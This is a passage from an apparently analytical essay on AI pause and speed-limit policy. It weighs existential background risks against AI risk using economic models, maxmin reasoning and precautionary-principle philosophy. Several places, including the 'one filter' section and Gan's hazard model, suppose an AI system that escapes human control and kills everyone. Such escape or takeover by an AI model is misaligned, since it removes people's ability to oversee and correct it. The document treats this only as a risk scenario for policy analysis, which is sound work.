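Stephen McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reached a more favorable view of delay by separating two kinds of background danger. *State risks*, such as nuclear war and asteroid strikes, last as long as the world is vulnerable to them. *Step risks* come with a particular event, such as the invention of a new weapon. McAleese used estimates from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear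 war, climate change, and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural risks together.

The state risks add up to about 0.003% a year. McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those figures, a year's delay prevents about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

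The step risks are much larger. Ord put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century, unforeseen risks at 1 in 30 and other risks from human activity at 1 in 50. Together they total about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly over a century, they add less than 0.1 percentage points a year, so they wouldn't outweigh McAleese's one point from safety research. But step risks do not arrive evenly, so a short delay may add almost nothing if it ends before a dangerous technology appears, and several points if it ends just afterward.

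McAleese concludes that one more year of delay would probably help but that hundreds would not. Safety research would eventually have diminishing returns, while the risk from other inventions might continue to grow. He would also slow those inventions, so that people would not have to face them without AI's help during the delay.

### The sum with a 2026 estimate of AI risk

Irving's 50% estimate, from October 2026, is ten times the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. We can redo the calculation for a ten-year pause with both estimates, counting only survival. If development proceeds now, the AI risk is p. Pausing adds a background risk of q, so it is worthwhile only if the AI risk after the pause is below 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − q).

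| Yearly background risk | Needed AI risk after the pause, if 50% now | Needed AI risk after the pause, if 5% now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (Ord's state risks) | below 49.98% | below 4.97% |
| 0.09% (Ord's state and step risks) | below 49.5% | below 4.1% |
| 0.165% (the 2008 conference) | below 49.2% | below 3.4% |
| 1% (a much more dangerous world) | below 44.7% | impossible |

For someone who agrees with Irving, a decade of research would have to cut the AI risk by only half a percentage point to make up for the background risk in the second row. Even if other catastrophes had a 1% chance each year, cutting the AI risk from 50% to 44% would be enough. With a starting risk of 5%, the research must remove about a sixth of the AI risk in the second row and about a third in the third, and in the last row even perfectly safe AI after the pause would not make up for the background risk.

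The background figures are older than Irving's and could be too high or too low. Ord's may overstate the risk that matters here, because they include some catastrophes that people would survive and some that AI would not prevent. They may also understate it, because they date from 2020, before AI systems could give much help to someone designing a weapon. The table also leaves out the ordinary deaths that dominate Bostrom's model. If it included them, a pause would need to achieve considerably more to be worthwhile.

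An official may take both Irving's 50% and the 1% background risk seriously but consider nothing worse credible. Under maxmin expected utility, that official should pause if everyone agrees that a decade of research would bring the AI risk below 44.7%, and can decide this without knowing which forecaster is right.

### Whether AI would make the background safer

The analysis so far has assumed that successful AI ends every other danger. Bostrom gives reasons to expect at least some protection, since superintelligence could help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. But weaker AI developed before superintelligence might make those weapons easier to produce. It might also lead to swarms of autonomous drones, undermine political institutions, or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a major war.

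Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, separate the risk that comes from time spent at a dangerous level of technology from the risk of moving to a new one. If the world takes 50 years to pass through technology that carries a 0.2% yearly risk, the total risk is 9.5%. Doubling the speed reduces it to 4.9%. By contrast, if launching superintelligence carries a 10% risk, launching it sooner does not reduce that risk and may increase it by leaving less time to prepare.

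An earlier version of this work by Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a "time of perils", when people can already build doomsday weapons but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth can then improve the long-run chance of survival even if it makes the next few years more dangerous. A permanent halt during this period would be the worst choice, because the yearly risk would never end.

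Superintelligence may also arrive too late to protect people from some dangers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) include highly destructive technologies among the challenges that very rapid AI progress could bring. They argue that people cannot leave all of these challenges for superintelligence to solve, because some will arise before it is available to help.

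To see how much this matters, take the earlier example in which a pause reduces AI risk from 20% to 5%, and suppose other dangers would normally carry a 5% risk during the pause. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Effect of AI on other dangers | Survival if proceeding | Survival if pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AI removes them | 80% | 90% |
| AI makes no difference | 76% | 90% |
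| AI raises them to 10% on the way, and the pause comes first | 72% | 90% |
| AI has already raised them to 20% for the length of a pause, and only a launch would remove them | 80% | 76% |

Pausing is better in the first three rows and worse in the last, where the background risk is above the 15.8% threshold from the earlier example. An early pause prevents the new weapons from appearing, while a late one leaves people exposed to them without the more advanced AI that might provide a defense.

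Plain maxmin ranks the two policies equally in all four rows, because under either one everyone could die. It would favor an early pause only if AI were the source of every fatal danger on the list. For example, if the only possible pandemic came from a virus that AI had helped to design, pausing before AI could help design it would keep the pause's worst outcome at 60. Unlike the natural pandemic in the all-risks frame, this one therefore does not weaken the case for pausing when it is added to the list.

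Bostrom recommends pausing for safety research when an AI system is nearly finished, because researchers learn most from studying it then. This is also the most dangerous time to pause, since other people may already be using similar systems to build weapons, so he thinks the pause should be short. Doubling the ordinary death rate during the pause shortens his recommended delays only slightly, though a larger increase in danger would shorten them more.

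A pause might also last longer than planned. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to a long slump. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban. If a pause planned for ten years lasted 50, at a background risk of 0.09% a year, the accumulated risk would rise from 0.9% to 4.4%. If the AI risk was 5% at the start, even eliminating it entirely would barely make up for the risk accumulated during the delay.

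## Two 2026 models of AI speed limits and the outcomes they include

Instead of pausing AI development, as in the previous section, a government could limit its speed. Two economics papers from 2026 use worst-case reasoning to design such limits. In one, the worst case concerns what an AI company knows and wants, and in the other it concerns how much safety research achieves. Both use ordinary probabilities for the disaster itself, and neither includes the wars and pandemics that AI might prevent.

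### A cap that moves as people learn

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator and a firm that develops a new technology. The technology is either good, meaning that more of it makes society better off, or bad, meaning that more of it makes society worse off. The regulator and the firm start with the same estimate of the probability that it is good. In each period the firm chooses how far to scale the technology up, and it can never scale it back down.

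People learn about the technology by doing and by waiting. Scaling it up can reveal problems that do not appear at small scale, but by then the harm may be permanent. Waiting also brings information but delays any benefits. The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator, who cannot tell what else the firm might find out.

The firm also cares less about harm, or more about gains, than society does. Suppose full deployment is worth 10 to society if the technology is good and −100 if it is bad, and the firm counts only half the harm. The firm then wants to deploy if the chance that the technology is good is above 50/60, or about 83%, while society wants deployment only if it is above 100/110, or about 91%.

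Between those two figures, the firm is optimistic enough to continue, but society would prefer it to stop. An earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), calls this "weak optimism" and shows that it can make a simple tax on development fail badly. In the worst case, the firm learns nothing at first, and then each stretch without a disaster makes it just confident enough to continue. Society's expected losses can then be unlimited. This could easily happen with a technology whose harms are rare and extreme, since people may take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.

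The 2026 paper proposes an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it were in control and had only its own information. The firm pays no tax below the cap and faces an unlimited penalty above it. In the example, with a 90% chance that the technology is good, deployment is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 to society, so the cap is zero. If a year of waiting raises that chance to 95%, deployment is worth 4.5 and the cap allows it.

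### Why the cap gives the best guarantee

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other system of taxes, subsidies and limits has a better worst case. The worst case is taken across every way the firm might learn and every degree to which it might favor gains over harms.

In a one-period version of the example, a firm that the regulator leaves alone is worth 9 to society if it will discover the truth before deploying and −1 if it discovers nothing. A cap of zero gives society 0 in either case, so the regulator gives up a possible 9 to avoid a possible −1.

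The proof has two parts. First, no policy can guarantee society more than it would get if the regulator controlled the technology directly, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Second, the cap always does at least this well. If the firm scales up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops short, it must have seen something that worries it even though it is keener on the technology than society is, so society gains from the caution too. For example, a firm that thinks the chance of a good technology is only 80% gains 2 by holding back, and society gains 12. It is harder to show that society also gains when a firm slows down to wait for more news. Koh and Sanguanmoo show this by working backward from the last period.

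The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Among the policies with the best worst case, the adaptive speed limit is then the only one that the regulator would never later want to replace with a policy that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some.

To prove this, Koh and Sanguanmoo first show that any policy with the best worst case must have the same cap and let the firm reach it without a net charge. Such a policy could still pay the firm a bonus for scaling up to the cap. But once development is under way, the regulator would do better to cancel the bonus, because it might lead a firm to ignore bad news. Removing every such bonus, starting from the last period and the highest level, leaves only the cap.

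The right cap depends on the probability that the technology is bad, so the theorems do not determine how strict it should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the six-month pause that a 2023 open letter proposed "premature" in hindsight, and think AI may still be some way from needing any limit. Someone with Irving's 50% estimate could accept both theorems and want a cap of zero today.

### A halt that scores zero

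The model has only two states, a good technology and a bad one, and zero deployment scores zero in both. Plain maxmin would keep the cap at zero as long as the technology could be bad, because the worst outcome is −100 with deployment and 0 without it. Koh and Sanguanmoo avoid this by averaging over the two states and applying the worst-case rule only to the firm.

The model gives halting a value of zero, so the only loss from a halt is the benefit people miss. In an extension of the model, a bad technology can also become good over time, for example because researchers find a way to prevent the harm. But the world without the technology never becomes more dangerous over time.

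We can add such a danger to the one-period example, although this extension is not in the paper. Suppose halting lowers society's payoff by 2 because it leaves in place a background risk that deployment would remove, whether the technology is good or bad.

| Choice | Good technology (90%) | Bad technology (10%) | Average in the original example | Average with background risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
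| Halt | 0, or −2 with background risk | 0, or −2 with background risk | 0 | −2 |
| Deploy | 10 | −100 | −1 | −1 |

Because deployment here is all or nothing, the cap jumps from zero to full deployment once the loss from halting exceeds 1. That threshold would be about 1.1 if only a good technology removed the background risk. If the firm could deploy part of the technology, and the harm grew with the square of the amount deployed, the cap would be 45% of full deployment without the background risk. With that risk, the cap would be 55%, assuming each unit of deployment removed an equal share of the risk.

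The background risk changes the level of the cap, but a cap may still be the best form of regulation. Only differences between payoffs matter, so we can add 2 to every payoff and again score halting as zero. Deployment is then worth 12 if the technology is good and −98 if it is bad, which fits the original assumptions about society's payoffs.

The assumption about the firm is harder to keep. Society now wants deployment if the chance of a good technology is above 98/110, or about 89%. A firm that counted all 100 points of harm, but got no benefit from a safer world, would deploy only if that chance were above 91%. At 90%, society would want deployment but the firm would refuse. A cap cannot force the firm to deploy, so the regulator might need a subsidy. The theorem's assumption holds only if the firm counts less than about 82 of the 100 points, which is plausible for a company that keeps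 most of the profits and bears little of the harm.

The proof also works only if deploying more of a bad technology always makes the outcome worse. That would not hold if, for example, 1% of full deployment were enough to remove the whole background risk, because that 1% would do 1 point of harm and 2 points of good even if the technology were bad.

If officials knew only that the loss from halting was between 0 and 2, and applied the worst-case rule to that loss as well, halting would be worth −2 at worst and deployment −1, so they would deploy. If the loss of 2 stood for a 2% chance of a catastrophe worth −100, and that catastrophe were listed as a separate outcome, as with the paused world earlier, the worst outcome of halting would be −100, the same as for deployment. Plain maxmin would then rank the two equally.

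### Other models with a safe old technology

Earlier economic models of regulating AI also treat life without the new technology as safe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing one that may lead to a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched may be unable to go back. Every year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming, no matter how few sectors have switched, so the best policy is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and speed up later.

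In the model, it is often optimal to adopt a technology more slowly if it grows faster. Potential damage grows along with the technology, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the enormous future benefits. As the technology's growth rate approaches the rate at which society discounts the future, optimal adoption falls almost to zero. This result assumes that the future benefits will still be available after the delay. A background risk that could destroy them would increase the loss from waiting, especially for the technologies with the largest potential benefits.

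In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) assumes instead that people can discover harms only by using AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it is harmful and also causes damage of 30 in each period. Full adoption in the first period is worth 10 − 12 = −2, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. If adoption is reversible, people will keep using AI in the second period only if it is safe, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, or 5.4 after a 10% discount for the delay. Adoption is therefore worth 3.4 in total, compared with 0 for never adopting.

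If laboratory research could reveal the same information during the first period, waiting would be the better choice, worth 5.4. So people who agree about the harms and benefits of AI can still disagree about its pace if they disagree about how we will learn which harms are real.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a different uncertainty, namely how much safety research reduces the danger from AI. A lab divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The regulator wants to promise that risk will never exceed a ceiling and that development will never fall too far behind schedule.

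The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its *hazard* is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger from using the current AI model, k is the danger from each unit of progress to a stronger model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S cuts the hazard in half. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, slowing down adds to the total danger from h and leaves the total from k unchanged. Unlike in their work, the risk that builds up with time comes only from AI, not from dangers such as nuclear war.

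Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for domestic regulation, so they are that group's judgments rather than measurements. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. The deadline allows any stage of progress to arrive up to 12 months late, roughly the time a rival country would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The ceiling limits the hazard to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

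Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the lab would need to halve it about 5.8 times. At Gan's central estimate of research productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if the lab uses all its computing power for safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, including the permitted delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as the central estimate, no policy can bring the hazard down to the ceiling in that time.

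A regulator who keeps the ceiling must then extend the deadline by as long as the research takes, and one who keeps the deadline must accept whatever risk remains. Gan compares this to an old choice in environmental economics between a pollution tax, which fixes the price of polluting but leaves the amount uncertain, and a limit, which fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain.

Both promises can be kept if productivity is at least 69% of the central estimate. The lab would spend a year only on safety research, then follow the original development schedule a year late. Because its computing power would have quadrupled by then, development would need only an eighth of its computers instead of half, and the lab could use the rest for more safety research. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years,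 and all of it over the first two.

Between 57% and 69%, Gan does not know whether any policy works. The plan also depends on early safety research still being useful for much stronger models. If half of the knowledge from that research is lost, the plan needs productivity about 7% above the central estimate.

### What a month of waiting is worth

For a short pause, Gan calculates:

value of a month = m × A − w

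Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total AI hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. The tradeoff is the same as in Binder's rule, except that the danger of waiting comes from AI systems already in use.

At the start of the 18 months, a month of ordinary safety research is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The scenario assumes that a 12-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the central productivity estimate to produce this drop.

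The value of waiting becomes negative after month 15.9, when dangerous models are already in use and there is little development left to protect. This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's advice to pause when the system is almost ready. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, Gan's model comes closer to that advice, and the best time for a year's pause is month 9.2. But waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 3 percentage points more than pausing immediately.

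Gan's model has no background risk, but adding one is simple if we assume that it stays constant and ends once development is complete. The loss from each month of delay is then w plus the monthly background hazard. The table shows the background risk that would cancel the benefit of a 12-month pause at the start, if computing power did not grow during the pause. The lower AI risks come from reducing all of Gan's hazards by the same proportion.

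| AI risk at full speed | Break-even background risk, central productivity | Break-even background risk, a quarter of that productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% a year | 25% a year |
| 10% | 6.4% a year | 2.2% a year |
| 5% | 3.2% a year | 1.1% a year |

All of these exceed the background risks in the previous section, including the 1% a year in that section's much more dangerous world. Leaving out background risk therefore does not explain why the pause does well in Gan's scenario. The omission would matter to someone who thought AI risk was low and safety research achieved very little.

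### The worst case under each rule

Gan also tests several rules while varying the productivity of safety research. Compute floors reserve fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety, which leaves 7.7% for making AI more capable. A pause with safety research stops capabilities work for 12 months and moves its computing power to safety. The ceiling slows development whenever the hazard would otherwise exceed the limit.

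The next table shows the chance of catastrophe under each rule. Gan adjusts the hazards so that it is always 75% at full speed.

| Rule | Central productivity | A quarter of that | Research achieves nothing | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% | 75% | None |
| Compute floors | 16.4% | 59.7% | 80.4% | 12 months |
| Pause with safety research | 20.2% | 54.5% | 70.1% | 12 months |
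| Ceiling | 64.5% | 95.1% | Development never finishes | 12 months, rising to 52 at a quarter of central productivity |

The ceiling does badly here even though it always keeps the monthly hazard within its limit. When research is weak, development has to slow so much that a low monthly hazard lasts for years and adds up to a very high total risk. Even with the deadline, staying exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. An official who judged policies by total risk would therefore reject the ceiling, even though it does well when policies are judged by their worst month.

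Whether the ceiling raises or lowers the risk relative to full speed also depends on how Gan adjusts the hazards. With the adjustment, the ceiling raises the risk from 75% to 81.6%. If the hazards stay fixed instead, halving productivity raises the risk at full speed to 93.5%, and the ceiling reduces it to 88.1%. The ceiling misses the deadline either way, with a delay of 25 months with the adjustment and 33 months without it.

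If an official wants the lowest total risk in the worst case, the best policy depends on the lowest research productivity the official finds credible. Compute floors are best if that minimum is the central estimate, but the pause is better if productivity could be a quarter of the central estimate or zero. If research might achieve nothing, the floors have a worse worst case than full speed, because they expose people to dangerous models for longer without making those models safer.

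A pause can help even when research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab then passes through the most dangerous stages more quickly. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard and saves 0.201 later. The same pause increases the risk if it begins after month 12.8. The benefit also depends on the assumption that taking the same steps faster is no more dangerous. If a sudden jump in capability is especially hard to control, the saving could disappear.

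The rival country appears in the model only as the deadline. A plan that is 13 months late fails, however much it reduces the risk of losing control of AI, while one that is 12 months late is penalized only for the lost services. The model therefore treats being overtaken as infinitely bad without describing what would happen next. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), applies the same model to agreements on AI restraint, and the only disaster it includes is still loss of control or another catastrophic AI failure. To decide whether a thirteenth month of safety research is worthwhile, a regulator would have to judge how bad it would be for the rival to take the lead, including any effect on the chance of war.

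## Which catastrophes are realistic enough to count

A regulator who lists war as a possible result of losing the lead in AI needs a standard for which possibilities belong on the list. Philosophers have argued about such standards mainly when discussing the precautionary principle. In the best-known version, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version, from the 1998 Wingspread conference, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out.

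Hansson's *The Limits of Precaution* (1997) treats maxmin as a formal version of the precautionary principle. One of its four conclusions is that precaution must apply to both sides, so anyone who asks for the worst result of acting must also ask for the worst result of not acting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm animals that drink the water. The example scores that harm as −5 and the death of the lake as −12. Experts hold three different opinions about what the treatment would do.

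| Choice | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Maxmin recommends doing nothing, which Hansson considers the precautionary choice because treatment could make the worst case worse. Minimax regret recommends treatment because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

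A pause for AI safety research could have the same structure. The research might make AI safe, it might be unnecessary, or it might be useless because nothing can make AI safe and somebody will build it eventually. With the lake's numbers, maxmin would recommend against pausing. If the analyst dismissed the third possibility as unrealistic, maxmin would recommend the pause, because the worst outcome would be −5 with a pause and −12 without one.

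Hansson also concluded that precaution requires comparable outcomes, since otherwise nobody can tell which is worst. AI outcomes are hard to compare. Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), argues that the list of existential threats should include a future in which people survive but AI systems compete with them for resources and leave them with very poor lives. An official who cannot say whether that future is better or worse than a war that kills most people during a pause cannot use maxmin to decide whether to pause AI development.

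Precautions that actors take separately can also increase the risk for everyone. If two rival countries each think the worst outcome is for the other to build superintelligence first, each might speed up its own work as a precaution, and both would then have less time to make AI safe.

Analysts have to leave out far-fetched scenarios, but Hansson found it difficult to say what principle they should use to decide which scenarios to exclude.

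### When a bare possibility is enough

The philosopher Neil Manson showed what happens if any possible catastrophe counts. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that Manson found three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. In the version he called the catastrophe principle, the harm is a catastrophe and the standard of evidence is only that, for all anyone knows, it could happen.

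Manson compared the catastrophe principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. But God might instead punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, a remedy might itself cause a catastrophe. If the principle rules out proceeding with AI merely because AI could kill everyone, it also rules out pausing, because a pause could leave people defenseless against a plague that AI would have stopped.

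Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to strong versions of the principle in 2005. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The first reply does not help with AI, because people fear extinction both from acting and from not acting. The second may be correct, but people disagree about the relative size of the two dangers.

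Raising the standard of evidence creates the opposite problem. Turner and Hartzell point out that the principle is meant for cases where the science is uncertain, so requiring good evidence could stop it from applying to them.

Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, suggests two tests that do not need probabilities. The paper is about nanotechnology, which critics feared would produce self-replicating machines and enthusiasts hoped would cure major diseases. Hansson accepts that a bare possibility can sometimes settle a decision. If a visitor to an arms factory is about to pull the trigger of a newly made pistol for fun, it is reasonable to warn that the pistol could be loaded. But people can invent an unlimited number of such possibilities, since almost any action could start a chain of events that ends in war.

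A catastrophe scenario fails the test of alternative effects if the action that leads to it could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. The scenario in which AI helps terrorists design a virus may fail this test, because AI could also help doctors design a vaccine. Loss of control is harder to offset this way, unless AI would also prevent some equally serious catastrophe.

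The test of alternative causes is whether something just as bad is equally plausible without the action. As in the earlier calculations, a war or pandemic therefore counts against pausing only if AI would have prevented it. Hansson rejects a similar argument that nanotechnology deserves support because it might make desalination cheap. Nobody knew which technology would do that, so without a credible outline of a solution, the argument supported research in general, not nanotechnology. By the same standard, someone who opposes a pause because of pandemics should explain how frontier AI would stop one, and why existing AI or ordinary medicine would not. Someone who supports a pause because they fear loss of control should explain why it would make that outcome less likely rather than just postpone it.

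### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the principle by limiting when it applies. In his example, which Sunstein quotes, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the probabilities would choose the second option, as maxmin recommends. Gardiner kept Rawls's three conditions for using maxmin and added a fourth, that the outcomes be realistic. The table applies these four conditions to pausing as a precaution against AI and to proceeding as a precaution against other dangers.

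| Condition | Pausing as the precaution | Proceeding as the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Met, since estimates of AI risk range from 5% to 50% or more | Partly met, since there are good records for asteroids but not for engineered pandemics |
| People care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum | Doubtful, since a pause delays major medical and economic benefits | Doubtful, since proceeding gives up time that could make AI safer |
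| The rejected policy has unacceptable outcomes | Met if AI could kill everyone | Met if a preventable war or pandemic could kill everyone |
| The outcomes are realistic | Disputed | Disputed |

Another problem with the second condition is that it assumes the precaution guarantees an acceptable minimum. A pause does this when AI is the only risk considered. But if a fatal pandemic during the pause is also realistic, neither policy guarantees an acceptable minimum, and Gardiner's principle supports neither. Whether the second condition can be met therefore depends largely on the last row of the table.

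The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Someone who thinks this about extinction could support a pause even if it meant giving up enormous benefits. But they would have to treat extinction during a pause as equally bad, so this reading does not help them choose when extinction is a realistic possibility with or without a pause.

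Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, which costs a known premium and pays out after a disaster. A pause resembles insurance only if the years without advanced AI are fairly safe. Gardiner also thought his principle suited climate change and genetically modified crops. Sunstein says the crops example now looks badly out of date, which suggests that people can be wrong about whether the principle's conditions hold.

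*There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's whole approach because no single decision rule captures precaution. It uses navigation to show that different stages of a problem, from first noticing it to resolving it, call for different kinds of precaution. In *The precautionary principle*, Steele similarly suggests that the principle should guide how people set up a decision, not which rule they use. On this view, they should compare each act with feasible alternatives and represent all its potential outcomes, including uncertain ones. This would rule out both the AI-only frame and the non-AI frame, but an analyst would still need a standard for what counts as a potential outcome.

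### One filter for two catastrophes

Two scenarios are useful for comparing possible standards. In the first, an AI system designs increasingly capable successors, which escape human control and kill everyone. In the second, governments pause AI for ten years, and during the pause someone releases an engineered virus that kills everyone. Without the pause, AI would have stopped the virus.

The simplest filter is a probability cutoff, such as ignoring anything with less than a 1% chance over the ten years. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for a catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century works out at about 0.33% a decade, so the virus would not count. The median risk from AI in the 2023 survey was 5%. If that were the risk over the ten years, the AI catastrophe would count, and maxmin would recommend the pause. But the superforecasters' 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 works out at only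 about 0.26% a decade. On that estimate neither scenario counts, and maxmin recommends proceeding, by 100 to 60.

The length of the pause and the way the analyst groups dangers also matter. A 30-year pause would bring the risk from the virus up to the 1% cutoff. Ord's figures for all the non-AI dangers add up to about 0.9% a decade, so a 12-year pause would put their combined risk over the cutoff. Someone opposed to a pause could divide a 5% AI risk into ten kinds of 0.5% each and argue that each was too unlikely to count. To prevent this, an analyst would have to apply the cutoff to the total risk from each policy.

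If experts can give only a range, it seems reasonable to apply the cutoff to the highest realistic figure. The virus scenario would then count again for anyone who takes seriously a 1% yearly risk from dangers that AI would prevent, because that risk comes to 9.6% over ten years. With both scenarios counted, maxmin would rank the policies equally.

When the evidence for a model is poor, the analyst also has to count the chance of the virus if the model is wrong. Suppose the virus has a 2% chance under one model, and the analyst thinks that model has only a 30% chance of being right. If the virus has a 1% chance on average under the other plausible models, its total chance is (30% × 2%) + (70% × 1%) = 0.6% + 0.7% = 1.3%, above the cutoff. The first term alone, 0.6%, is below the cutoff, but it would be the correct total only if the virus were impossible whenever the model was wrong.

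A second filter admits any scenario consistent with known science. Uncontrollable AI and a virus that kills everyone probably both pass, since no known law of nature rules out either. This filter excludes very little. Even vacuum decay, which would be fatal under every policy, might pass.

Requiring a plausible mechanism is more informative. In the AI scenario, people can describe how a system might improve itself and pursue goals its designers did not intend, but it is much less clear how it would then defeat every human defense. In the virus scenario, people understand well how a virus spreads, but less well how one could kill everyone. The virus scenario also needs a second mechanism, by which AI would have detected the virus or produced a vaccine in time.

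If that second mechanism depends on AI that can do what the world's best scientists cannot, the analyst has already accepted some of the abilities that make loss of control plausible. A strict standard could therefore admit the AI scenario and reject the claim that AI would have stopped the virus. But if a much less capable system would be enough, accepting that claim does not commit the analyst to the AI scenario, and governments might be able to pause frontier AI while still allowing that system.

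According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik separates plausibility from probability. Scientists can judge a threat plausible because it has precedents, resembles something they understand or fits with other knowledge, even if they think it will almost certainly not happen. These criteria can conflict when applied to AI. Pandemics have many precedents, and new vaccines have stopped some diseases, but no machine has ever taken control from humanity. An analyst who requires a precedent will exclude the takeover scenario, and maxmin will then recommend proceeding with AI.

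This standard works badly for new technologies, whose worst effects may have no precedent. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, says that runaway AI is hard to quantify because it would be unprecedented, and global pandemics from new viruses because they are so rare. Requiring a precedent excludes runaway AI but may admit these pandemics, although people lack reliable probabilities for both.

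| Standard | AI scenario | Virus scenario | Maxmin's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility | Counts | Counts | Tie |
| At least 1% in ten years, using the survey's 5% for AI | Counts | Does not count | Pause |
| At least 1% in ten years, using the superforecasters' figure | Does not count | Does not count | Proceed |
| Consistent with known science | Counts | Counts | Tie |
| Similar events have happened before | Does not count | Counts | Proceed |

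An analyst can apply any of these standards evenhandedly and still favor one side, so it would help to choose the standard before seeing what it recommends. Some supporters of precaution require less evidence for worse harms, though always some minimum. That rule requires the same amount of evidence for both scenarios, because both end in extinction.

Which catastrophes count also depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the Wingspread version, AI companies would have to show that their systems are safe. But a global pause is also a major policy, and someone could ask its proponents to show that it is safe. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who argues that to rule out extremely high stakes, people must show that the relevant scenario is vanishingly unlikely. If we apply that burden to both sides, both catastrophes will usually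 stay on the list.

### What a precaution gives up

Sunstein asks how much maxmin would cost. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the probabilities. Maxmin would recommend banning it. If society can easily absorb a $10 million loss, the ban would be a mistake, and officials can see this without knowing any probabilities.

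Sunstein therefore finds maxmin most defensible when one policy's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not very different, and following the rule does not cause extremely large losses. The AI-only table meets the first condition, with worst cases of 0 and 60. Whether it meets the other two depends on how much better 100 is than 60. In the all-risks table, the worst cases are equally bad, so the main reason to use maxmin does not apply.

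He gives particular weight to "miracles", extraordinary benefits that a precaution might prevent, such as a cure for most diseases. A pause could also produce a miracle if researchers used the time to find a reliable way to control superintelligence. Farber suggests a form of precaution that also protects against losing the best case, using the same weighted average of best and worst outcomes as Hurwicz's rule.

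Precautions can also use up resources that people need for other dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other very bad hazards with probabilities as high as 90%. If it spends money to eliminate even one of the possible catastrophes, it might have nothing left for the hazards that are likely to happen. Even so, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it." That attitude is reasonable when the extra precautions only waste money, but not when the precaution is a pause that might itself lead to a catastrophe.

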